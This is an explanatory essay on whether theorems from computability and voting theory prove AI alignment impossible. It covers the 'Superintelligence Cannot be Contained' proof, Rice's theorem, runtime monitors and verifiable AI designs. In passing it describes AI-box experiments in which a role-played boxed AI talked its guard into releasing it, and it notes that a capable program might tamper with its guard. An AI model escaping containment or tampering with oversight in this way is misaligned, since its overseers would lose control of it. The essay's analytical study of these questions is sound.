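# Claims that AI alignment is provably impossible: what the theorems show and where they stop applying

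## What does an impossibility theorem prove, and what would show alignment impossible?

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence system to act in accordance with a stated target, such as its users' intentions or a set of values. In most alignment work, researchers train a model, test it, and try to fix the problems they find. Since 2016, a smaller body of papers and essays has argued that alignment can be proved mathematically impossible. The proofs come mostly from the theory of computation and the study of voting, and newspapers have reported some of them as showing that nobody can ever control an advanced AI.

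A theorem proves its conclusion only for cases that meet its premises. Whether any of these proofs shows that alignment is impossible depends on what it rules out and for which systems.

### Four targets

Writers in this field call at least four different things impossible:

1. Building an aligned system, one that does in fact act in accordance with its target.
2. Certifying a system, which means establishing that it is aligned.
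3. Containing a system, which means preventing it from harming people while still letting it act when it is harmless.
4. Specifying values, which means stating, or learning from people, what a system should aim at.

The proofs are also separate. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty theorems and conjectures, with separate entries for containing a superintelligence, verifying software and agents, controlling AI, serving many people's goals at once, and inferring preferences from behaviour.

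A system can meet one target and miss another. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It drove in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. Training had taught the agent to do what the score rewarded, but the score did not capture what its designers wanted. Developers of language models often try to learn the target from people instead, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A proof that such comparisons cannot reveal all of a person's values would be a result about specifying values, and would leave open whether a system can follow a narrower target that somebody has written down.

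How much an impossibility proof rules out depends on how narrowly it defines alignment. Gabriel distinguishes AI that follows instructions from AI that follows intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and a proof about one of these need not apply to the others.

A system can be aligned even if nobody can demonstrate it, just as a number can be prime before anyone has checked it. Impossibility results about certification therefore don't show that nobody can build an aligned system, though they still matter to whoever has to decide whether to switch a system on. Impossibility results about containment don't show it either. Containment is a precaution for systems whose aims are wrong or unknown, so even if every method of containment can fail, somebody may still build a system that doesn't need to be contained.

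The four targets are still not wholly independent. Gabriel argues that the way engineers build AI may limit which values they can put into it, because training by reward fits moral theories that maximise a total more easily than it fits theories built on rights. So a result about one target can apply to another, but this has to be argued separately.

### The form of the theorem

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing in a class C meets all of conditions 1 to n at once. Its premises are all the assumptions the proof uses, stated or not, including the choice of C.

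File compression is a small example. Let C be the set of all compressors, meaning all rules that turn a file (a string of 0s and 1s) into another string. The first condition is that the compressor is lossless, so a decompressor can always recover the original. The second is that every file gets shorter. No compressor meets both. There are eight files of three bits but only seven shorter strings (00, 01, 10, 11, 0, 1 and the empty string). At least two of the files must therefore compress to the same string, and a decompressor cannot recover both from it. The same argument works for any length n, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings.

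No lossless compressor can shrink every file, but compression is still possible because a compressor can shrink common files and lengthen rare ones. For example, a compressor for three-bit files can turn 000 into the single bit 0 and put a 1 in front of each of the other seven files. The first bit shows which rule was used, so the original can be recovered exactly. Seven of the eight files grow to four bits, but if nine files in ten happen to be 000, the average length falls from 3 bits to 1.3. Real compressors also rely on some files being much more common than others. With deflate, the method behind ZIP, a file that can't be shrunk need never grow by more than 5 bytes in every 65,535.

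If we instead drop the "lossless" requirement, a compressor can shorten every file by cutting off its last bit. JPEG and MP3 compression discard data more carefully, removing detail that people hardly notice.

The two small compressors are witnesses. A premise is necessary if the theorem fails without it, and a witness shows this by being a concrete case where all the other premises hold but the conclusion is false. A published proof can include unnecessary premises. Even if a textbook stated the compression theorem only for compressors that run on electronic computers, the theorem would still hold for a clockwork compressor, because the counting argument covers any rule. Likewise, pointing out that real AI systems lack some feature a proof assumes is not a rebuttal until someone shows that the theorem fails without that feature.

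A theorem can also depend on unlisted premises. A compressor that moves the last bit of each file into the file's name makes every three-bit file shorter and loses nothing, because the theorem only applies if the decompressor receives the string and no other information. An example that escapes the theorem can also be worthless. Turning every file into the empty string proves that "lossless" is a necessary premise, but nobody would want the product. People who argue about impossibility theorems often settle whether an escape exists and suppose they have also settled whether it is worth having.

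*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares the premises of an impossibility theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem proves only that one combination doesn't open the lock. Their example is Arrow's theorem about voting, which led economists to try other combinations of premises, with some success. They contrast it with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, where most physicists regard the premises as fixed. A theorem about alignment would be just as final if people could not do without any of its conditions.

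Which of a theorem's assumptions are fixed depends on what somebody is trying to do. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that even Bell's result, taken by itself, only constrains a certain kind of description of measurements. It does not rule out building a classical machine that reproduces the quantum statistics. Computer scientists have long treated impossibility results in their own field this way. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989), Lynch observed that developers who meet a proof of impossibility usually carry on. She argued that this need not be stubbornness, because they may settle for a high enough probability of getting what they want if they cannot guarantee it. Her examples include randomised methods by which computers on an unreliable network reach agreement. She considers the proof useful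 anyway because it forces people to state exactly what they assume and what their system achieves.

### Every case and any case

Many of the impossibility arguments about AI start from a 1930s result about programs. A program is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape of unlimited length. Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for an arbitrary program and input.

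Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure, meaning a single algorithm that must be right about every program, can determine whether a program halts or runs for ever. Suppose a checker outputs "halts" or "runs for ever" for any program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the output is "halts", and stops if the output is "runs for ever". The checker is wrong about this program whichever output it gives. A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is undecidable when, as here, no general procedure answers it correctly every time.

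The proof starts with a checker and then constructs a program that defeats it. It therefore shows that every checker fails on some program, but not that a single program defeats every checker. No program does, because for any given program one of two useless checkers is right: the one that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "runs for ever". For a single program, the important question is whether anyone can prove the answer.

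Mathematicians can often settle particular cases of a problem that no algorithm solves in general, and the best demonstration is a mathematical game called Busy Beaver. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take, from a blank tape, before it halts. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that it is 47,176,870. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, in a proof that the software Coq checked line by line. Specialised procedures dealt with all but 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of those 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ chaotic steps before it falls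 into a loop.

Success with five-state machines does not guarantee success with six. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the six-state value is still unknown, and finding it would mean solving a hard arithmetical problem that one of the machines encodes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 744-state machine that halts exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false, so settling whether it halts would settle the hypothesis. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel the axioms cannot prove that it does. Some individual cases therefore cannot be settled from a given set of axioms, but showing this takes a separate proof because it does not follow from undecidability alone.

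*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes the main procedures used on Busy Beaver. Each targets a particular kind of machine and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. They work because they can output UNKNOWN instead of having to decide every machine. Software verifiers can also leave cases undecided. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it approves every system that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. If the property is undecidable for a class of systems, no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for the whole class. For example, Frama-C's *Verifying the termination of programs with value analysis option -obviously-terminates* (2012) describes a check for C programs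 that is always right when it reports that a program stops, but may give no answer for some programs that do.

How often "unknown" comes up is an empirical matter. In *Solving the Unsolvable*, Vardi (2011) notes that a tool named Terminator found subtle termination errors in Microsoft's software. He explains such successes by saying that most real programs that stop do so for simple reasons, because programmers rarely think of deep ones. This explanation does not obviously apply to a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. However, the Busy Beaver machines had no human author either, and people have determined whether each one with five states halts.

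A proof that the question "is this program aligned?" is undecidable also proves that some programs, though possibly uninteresting ones, are aligned. This fits poorly with headlines about alignment being impossible. If no program were aligned, a verifier that rejected every program would always be right, so the question would be decidable.

### What a proof about alignment would need

A theorem against building aligned AI needs a condition about capability, because a program that prints nothing harms nobody and a pocket calculator does what its users intend. It has to show that no system people could build is both capable enough to be worth having and aligned with a given target. It also has to specify the target and how closely a system must keep to it, since a proof that nothing is perfectly aligned in every conceivable situation is compatible with systems that go wrong once in a thousand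 years.

Developers who want to certify a system only need good enough evidence about the program they intend to run, and they have some choice over which program that is. A theorem against certification would therefore have to do more than show that every checker fails on some program. A theorem against containment would have to show that any arrangement that lets a capable system do useful work also leaves an unacceptable risk of harm. A theorem about values would have to show that no way of stating or learning them produces a target people could accept, even a modest one.

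A defender of the impossibility thesis can question what counts as "good enough" or "acceptable" in those sentences. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who take these theorems seriously as warnings, conclude that the results from logic and computability rule out 100 percent guarantees but leave probabilistic ones attainable. They then ask how much is enough. If a single failure of a superintelligent system could be the last one, "in every case" may be a condition that people cannot give up, much as a bank cannot accept lossy compression of its accounts. This is a serious reply, but it is an argument about stakes and does not follow from any theorem in computability.

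The published arguments fall into a few groups. The best known apply the halting problem, and Rice's theorem, which extends it to other questions about what programs do, to containing AI systems and certifying that they are safe. Others accept that a check may exist in principle but argue that it would take too long to run, or that no finite set of tests can rule out a rare disaster. Arrow's theorem and related results concern attempts to serve many people whose preferences conflict. Other results concern learning what people value from their behaviour, when very different values could lead to the same behaviour. The broadest arguments conclude that people cannot remain in control of an AI more intelligent than they are, however they build it.

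## Does the halting problem show that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

The best-known impossibility proof about AI takes about a page and relies on the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) published it as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people.

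"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of ways to control a superintelligence. Some methods try to give it acceptable motives. Others limit what it can do, for example by sealing it in a "box" with few or no channels to the outside world. A perfect seal would keep people safe but make the machine useless to them. Through even a narrow channel, the machine might persuade someone to let it out.

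Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether experts who could test a superintelligent machine in a perfect box could reliably work out when it is safe to let it act. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Leaving it in the box forever does not count as containment under this definition.

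### The proof

Let R be a program and D its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. It must always finish, and it must compute the answer in isolation so that the computation itself harms nobody. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then disables R if the answer is TRUE or lets it run if FALSE.

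To show that no program can compute Harm for every R and D, they construct a program named HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine, and it does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

Step 1 harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes on its own tape. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches step 2. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.

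Suppose a program could compute Harm. Applied to HaltHarm with the input (T, I), it would return TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T runs forever. It would therefore solve the halting problem for every machine and every input, which Church and Turing proved impossible. So no program computes Harm, which means that the harming problem is undecidable (the paper's Theorem 1).

The proof is correct, and it applies however intelligent the checker is. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from physics that no machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Even a machine with a hypothetical device that correctly answered every halting question about ordinary programs could not decide the halting problem for other machines with the same device, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) explains.

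Theorem 1 is about all programs, so Alfonseca and colleagues need a further step to apply it to superintelligence. Their Assumption 2 has three parts. The AI's program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine from its description. The possible inputs D include everything that a universal machine could run. The language of R includes at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people. They infer that a superintelligent machine is, for their purposes, a superset of all Turing machines, and conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable.

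They explain immediately afterwards that this means no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem. An earlier version with the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) had the same proof without this explanation, and its abstract concluded that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment".

### Rice's theorem

If step 2 of HaltHarm is replaced with some other program, the same argument shows that some other property is undecidable. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953, that no general procedure can decide which programs have a given property if the property is semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how the program computes them. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

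*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues that nobody can verify the alignment of a generally intelligent AI, gives the standard proof in an appendix. Take any non-trivial semantic property P and a program that runs forever on every input, and so never outputs anything. Suppose this silent program lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property, and a procedure that decides one also decides the other.) Since P is non-trivial, some program Q has it. For any Turing machine T and input I, write a program M that takes an input y, runs T on I, and then, if T stops, runs Q on y.

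If T halts on I, then M gives the same outputs as Q, so M has P because P is semantic. If T doesn't halt, M never outputs anything, so it lacks P. A procedure that decided P would therefore solve the halting problem. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) proves the same theorem without a self-referring program. It starts from the fact that no algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. The proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) verified the argument.

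Both conditions are necessary. If every program has a property, a checker that always outputs "yes" is right, so the theorem fails for trivial properties. It can also fail for properties that are not semantic. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which a checker can decide by running the program for seven steps.

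Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the semantic condition in Rice's theorem. They state that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, which would make it impossible to count a machine's states. They then argue that because some machines display superintelligence and some don't, no procedure can decide which do, and people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

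Fox objects to this step. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. All other traits are syntactic, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. Fox proves that any non-trivial trait with a limit on running time is syntactic, because adding pointless loops to a program slows it down without changing its outputs. Every machine within the limit therefore has an equivalent that exceeds it.

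Fox conjectures that a program counts as intelligent only if it answers within some time limit. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. If the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem does not show that it is impossible to decide whether a program is intelligent, and Alfonseca and colleagues give no other proof.

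The claim could still be true, because some syntactic traits are undecidable. Fox proves this for any trait that consists of a non-trivial semantic trait plus a finite number of extra machines. A checker that could decide the whole trait could also decide the semantic part by excluding a list of the extra machines, which would contradict Rice's theorem. Fox suggests using this result to prove that intelligence is undecidable. That can't work if the definition of intelligence includes a time limit, because any semantic trait that at least one machine has is also shared by arbitrarily slow machines.

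Properties that concern running time can also be undecidable because of the halting problem. Computer scientists often ask whether a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Given a program T and an input I, we can write a second program that, on an input of n symbols, runs T on I for n steps. If T is still running after those n steps, the second program stops. If T has halted, the second program runs for another 2ⁿ steps. Its running time therefore grows exponentially exactly when T halts on I, so no procedure can answer the question for every program.

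Fox agrees that if harm depends on a machine's outputs alone, containment is a semantic property and Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. But Fox thinks a contained machine must also avoid leaking dangerous information while it computes. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then carry on as usual. Its outputs would not change, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. This extra requirement makes containment a syntactic property, so Rice's theorem no longer shows that it is undecidable.

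Theorem 1 survives this objection because its proof doesn't use Rice's theorem. The proof only requires running T on I without harming anyone, then doing something harmful if T halts. A stricter definition of containment does not obviously rule out either step. Fox's distinction therefore weakens the claim about recognising intelligence much more than the claim about predicting harm.

Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, citing experiments from 2002. In these, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI over text chat and persuaded the person guarding the box to release it in three games out of five. The experiments are evidence that people make poor guards, but they have little bearing on whether an algorithm can decide which machines are contained.

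### Errors on the safe side

Harm must classify every program correctly, so it can't pass a harmful program or flag a harmless one. The impossibility disappears if only the first kind of error matters, because a controller can avoid that error by disabling every program.

Nobody would want a controller that blocks everything, and the definition of "containable" excludes it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider treats it as the strictest version of a more general strategy. Designers who need a computer system to prevent certain acts can always enforce a stricter rule instead, which still prevents those acts but also blocks some acceptable ones.

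Most of the useful options lie in between. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives an example. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, but one can decide whether it stops within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of its input in that time, so a checker can run it on every possible beginning of the input. A checker that approves only programs that stop within 100 steps never approves one that runs forever, but it also rejects a program that would have stopped at step 101.

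Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in practice, people will have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This fairly describes a checker that must label every program "harmful" or "harmless", but the proof doesn't show that any of the errors have to be dangerous. A sound verifier errs only by rejecting harmless programs.

They also say that mathematics limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. Undecidability alone does not establish this. It shows that a checker that never approves a harmful program cannot approve every harmless one, but the checker may still approve the AI in question.

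### Preventing harm without predicting it

Harm has to return its answer before R runs, but people can be safe from a program without knowing in advance what it will do, as long as something stops it in time.

The programs that defeat every possible version of Harm are easy to contain. A guard can let HaltHarm run T on I, perhaps forever, and block the call to HarmHumans() if HaltHarm ever reaches it. This prevents the harm without determining whether T halts, and a program that never makes the call runs exactly as it would without the guard.

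Computer security has a theory of such guards. Hamlen and colleagues point out that determining in advance whether a program will ever perform a prohibited act is equivalent to solving the halting problem. A guard can still enforce the prohibition by intervening when the program is about to perform the act. In one of their examples, no program may write to the part of the disk that the computer starts from. Before each step, the guard works out what the program would do next for every symbol it might read, and halts the program if any of these actions would be a forbidden write. Firewalls and the memory protection in ordinary operating systems also monitor programs as they run.

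Schneider proved that a guard of this kind can enforce only rules that forbid some bad event, where each violation occurs at a definite point. It can't make a program eventually do something good. It can't enforce even some rules that do forbid a bad event. For example, it can't guarantee that no user waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. An AI that ran a power grid could likewise harm people by doing nothing, and halting it might make matters worse.

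The guard also has to recognise every way of performing the forbidden act. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages is only as good as its list of ways to send one, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. The program must also be unable to tamper with the guard, which is hard to ensure if the program is much more intelligent than the guard's builders.

Timing is also a problem. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back. After a program signals that it has finished, the service can safely lend the resource to another program only if the first will never use it again. Deciding whether it will is equivalent to solving the halting problem, and a guard that waits for a violation will detect it too late.

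A boxed AI could create the same difficulty by asking to send a program to a computer outside the box. If the guard has no power over that computer, it has to decide in advance whether the program will ever do harm there, which no checker can do in general for HaltHarm. The guard can refuse all such requests, but then it also blocks the harmless ones.

A better reply on behalf of Alfonseca and colleagues is that real harm isn't labelled in a program. Their Assumption 2 includes an explicit operation called HarmHumans(), so the guard in the example only has to check for that name. A real AI might harm people through plausible advice, or through a true sentence published at the wrong moment, and a guard could not recognise the harm by inspecting the advice or the sentence. This is probably a more serious obstacle to containment than undecidability. But it arises because it is hard to predict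 how people and the world will respond to an action. It would remain even if every question about programs were decidable, and Theorem 1 is no evidence for it.

### Able to run any program

The proof also requires that the program can be any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, addressed this premise in a reply dated 25 February 2021, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It was partly a response to popular summaries, many of which presented the paper as showing that complex AI cannot avoid unintended consequences.

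Engineers, CSER argues, need to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

This shows that Theorem 1 alone implies nothing about a given AI. It doesn't yet answer Assumption 2, because even a single program can be unpredictable across its inputs. For example, an interpreter runs whatever program it receives as input, and no procedure can tell for every input whether it will halt. Suppose a superintelligence were an interpreter connected to the world and would carry out any program it was given, including programs that call HarmHumans(). Then no procedure could decide for every input whether it would do harm.

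CSER answers this with its most important point, that being able to run any program is different from running arbitrary ones. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could execute any program, but people have reasons for choosing what they work on. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and doubts whether a system that systematically executed them would deserve to be called superintelligent.

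Deleting step 2 of HaltHarm shows the gap exactly. The remaining program runs any Turing machine on any input and stops if that machine halts. It meets every part of Assumption 2, since it can simulate a universal machine and its language still includes HarmHumans(), although it never uses that operation. No general procedure can tell whether the program will halt on a given input. Yet a controller would always be right to let it run, because it harms nobody on any input. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain for step 1, the simulated machine affects only its own tape.

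Corollary 3 therefore holds for the class of machines that meet Assumption 2 as a whole, because a programmer could attach HaltHarm to any of them, but it does not follow for any particular machine. Proving it for a particular machine would require a stronger assumption, such as that the AI carries out, with real effects, whatever program its input describes. Developers have no obvious reason to build such a machine.

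No physical computer strictly meets Assumption 2, because a universal Turing machine needs an unlimited tape. A computer with finite memory and no new input must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A procedure can therefore decide in principle which will happen, though it might take longer than the age of the universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about restricted programs. They accept that formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and they mention its use in train scheduling. But they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because people would want its help with society's hardest problems, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They say it seems unavoidable that a machine for that purpose would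 have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input, and run on software written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation.

If this argument worked, it would supply the link to capability that Theorem 1 lacks, because people could not have an AI that was both useful and possible to check. However, Alfonseca and colleagues assert this link without proving it.

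The point about Turing-complete languages does little to support the claim. A program that prints one line is no harder to check when it is written in such a language. CSER also mentions a much more complex program, an operating system, that researchers have proved to be correctly implemented.

Hard problems also don't have to involve arbitrary computations. Climate scientists, for example, choose in advance how many steps a simulation will run for. CSER notes that the routines that help a system solve its problems will tend to halt. An AI could put a time limit on every calculation it starts and lose very little. If T is limited to a billion steps, we can decide whether HaltHarm harms anybody by running T in isolation for that many steps and checking whether it has halted.

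The argument is stronger as a claim about current engineering. A proof of safety needs an exact description of what counts as harm and of how the AI's actions lead to it, and nobody has one for a machine that fights epidemics. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that, fortunately, the task is not to work out how to control a highly intelligent black box, since people decide what goes into the machines they build. But Fox points out that researchers understand modern deep learning systems very poorly, and that some of their power may depend on their being hard to understand. If so, the systems people most want to use may also be the riskiest to treat as ordinary software. It is therefore unclear whether developers could design a capable AI whose safety can be checked, and the halting problem does not settle this.

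Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment to the Busy Beaver problem. They think it reasonable to assume that judging whether a superintelligence could harm people is harder than finding the record-holding Turing machine of a given size. The five-state machines, about 40 of which were still unresolved when they wrote, show that even small programs can be hard to analyse. But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove harmless. For example, the version of HaltHarm without step 2 harms nobody even if T has a billion states, and the proof takes one line.

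Neither side claims that advanced AI will be easy to predict. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues write that computability theory cannot determine whether people could have the same confidence in a superintelligence.

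## Could an AI be built so that its alignment can be checked?

The halting problem rules out any checker that is right about every program. But developers choose which program to build, so they could build only kinds that can be checked. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and published a revised version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

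### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues assume a judge program that reads an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable and False otherwise. A model is aligned if the judge returns True for its output on every input. Rice's theorem then implies that no general procedure can determine which models are aligned.

"Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment" argues that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but it doesn't conclude that aligned AI is impossible. It proposes building systems from a few models proved to be aligned, using a few operations proved to preserve alignment. Every system built this way is also aligned, and there are infinitely many of them. The record of a system's assembly serves as the proof, so nobody has to inspect the finished system.

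The method depends on finding operations that preserve the right property. Running one program after another preserves halting, since two finite running times add up to a finite one. But if the judge accepts any output that is at most twice the input, a program that doubles a number passes, while running it twice quadruples the number and fails. Melo and colleagues don't offer a set of parts for building a useful aligned AI. They write that their article makes no empirical contribution and that they intend to apply the idea to language models later.

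The one construction they describe fully is a filter. It runs the judge on each output of any model that always halts, and replaces every rejected output with a dummy output that the judge accepts. The whole system then satisfies the judge on every input. So a system can be provably aligned with a given judge even if nobody understands the model inside it. But the system may be useless if the judge rejects most of what the model produces.

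This moves the difficulty into the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The judge has to be a program that always finishes and can tell from an input and an output whether the output is acceptable. Every input must also have an acceptable output. Nobody knows how to write such a program for, say, medical advice. Developers train classifiers to do a similar job, but Melo and colleagues point out that these learned filters come with no proof.

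A language model stops after a fixed number of steps, but an AI agent calls the model again and again, possibly forever, so a judge of single outputs doesn't cover the whole run. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent into a final state, for example with a counter. They also suggest giving it the utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and the penalty C(t) grows with time t until it exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees that the agent eventually halts, but it does so only if the agent really maximises U and does better by stopping than by carrying on. Maximising U means pursuing the objective the designers wrote down, and Melo and colleagues set out to determine whether a trained system does that. A counter outside the model avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on the agent's objective.

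Even when halting is decidable for a class of systems, their other properties, including alignment, may not be, although Melo and colleagues write that they are. For any Turing machine T, consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints "bad" if T has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This program always halts, but it prints "bad" for some n if and only if T halts, so no general procedure can decide whether programs of this kind ever print "bad". A checker also needs a limit on the length of the input, or a fixed limit on running time, which restricts how much input a program can read. The neural networks in the paper's example have such a limit. If their inputs are L bits long, a checker can try all 2^L of them.

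### What finite memory is worth

Real computers already have limits of this kind because their memory is finite, so the halting theorem doesn't apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it receives no new input and is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it will never halt.

By itself, this helps very little in practice. A memory of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, and going through them at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems whose limit is nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000, but even 2⁸⁰ steps would take 38 million years at the same speed.

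They also argue that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. But checking whether a machine halts takes only about twice its memory. The checker runs two copies of the machine, one at double speed, and if the fast copy ever lands in the same state as the slow one, the machine is in a loop. The main constraint is running time. A finite program can still run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, but it has to contain the checker, so it needs more memory than the machines the checker is for.

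Visiting every state is the crudest way to check a program, and the number of states measures how much work that method takes. Other methods can take far less. A program that counts down from 2¹⁰⁰ to zero and then stops passes through more than 10³⁰ states, but the proof that it stops takes one line, because the counter falls by one at each step and can't fall forever. Finite memory makes an answer possible in principle, but developers need a useful AI whose safety has a proof of manageable length, and they can't find out whether such an AI exists by counting states.

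### Every finite machine at once

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain replied directly to Melo and colleagues in his June 2026 paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau accepts that a checker can in principle decide whether one finite machine is safe. But he argues that a generally intelligent AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration of hardware, and that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out such a guarantee.

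Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them. First-order logic is the standard language for describing structures, and its sentences can refer to "every object" or "some object", but not to "every set of objects". One sentence that is true in every finite structure is that if the objects stand in a line, one of them comes last. This is false for the whole numbers, which are infinite and have no last member.

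The proof uses the halting problem again. For any Turing machine T, one can write a first-order sentence stating that a structure is a complete record of a run of T, from its start until it halts. If T halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which this sentence is true. If T never halts, the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually list this negation for each T that never halts. Running the algorithm alongside T would then determine whether T halts, which no algorithm can do for every T.

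This theorem is correct, but developers don't have to answer the question it addresses. One AI on one computer is one structure, and by Gumbau's Corollary 2, exhaustive search can decide whether it is safe. The same holds for a list of computers, or for all computers up to a given size. Trakhtenbrot's class has no upper limit on size, so it includes structures with more objects than there are atoms in the observable universe.

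Even when structures can be any size, the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all sentences. Mathematicians often prove particular statements about all finite cases. For instance, a textbook proof that a sorting method works covers lists of every length.

Gumbau also argues that checking a single structure can take an infeasible amount of computing time in the worst case. He wants a universal guarantee mainly because the AI might modify itself and so turn into any of the other configurations.

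### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau represents self-modification as a rule Φ, a computable function that takes any program and returns its next version. Let P be the safety property. A program preserves P if it and its next version both have P or both lack it. According to Theorem 7, if three conditions hold, no general procedure can decide which programs preserve P. First, the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Second, a program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, and its next version must be unsafe too. Third, what the new version computes must depend only on what the old version computed. Preserving P is then a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

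Gumbau then concludes, in Corollary 4, that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, P is the property of giving an output for every input, and Φ removes a program's answers to all inputs except 0. This rule meets every condition of Theorem 7, but no program it produces has P. An algorithm that always predicts "the next version will lack P" is therefore right about every program that has P now. In this example, no algorithm can decide which programs have P now.

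A corrected version is easy to prove. Suppose a harmless program stores a Turing machine T and an input I, and at the next step replaces itself with HaltHarm, the program that runs T on I and then harms people. No general procedure can tell, for every T and I, whether the replacement is safe. So checking an AI that may rewrite itself in any way raises another undecidable question, but designers don't have to allow such unrestricted rewriting.

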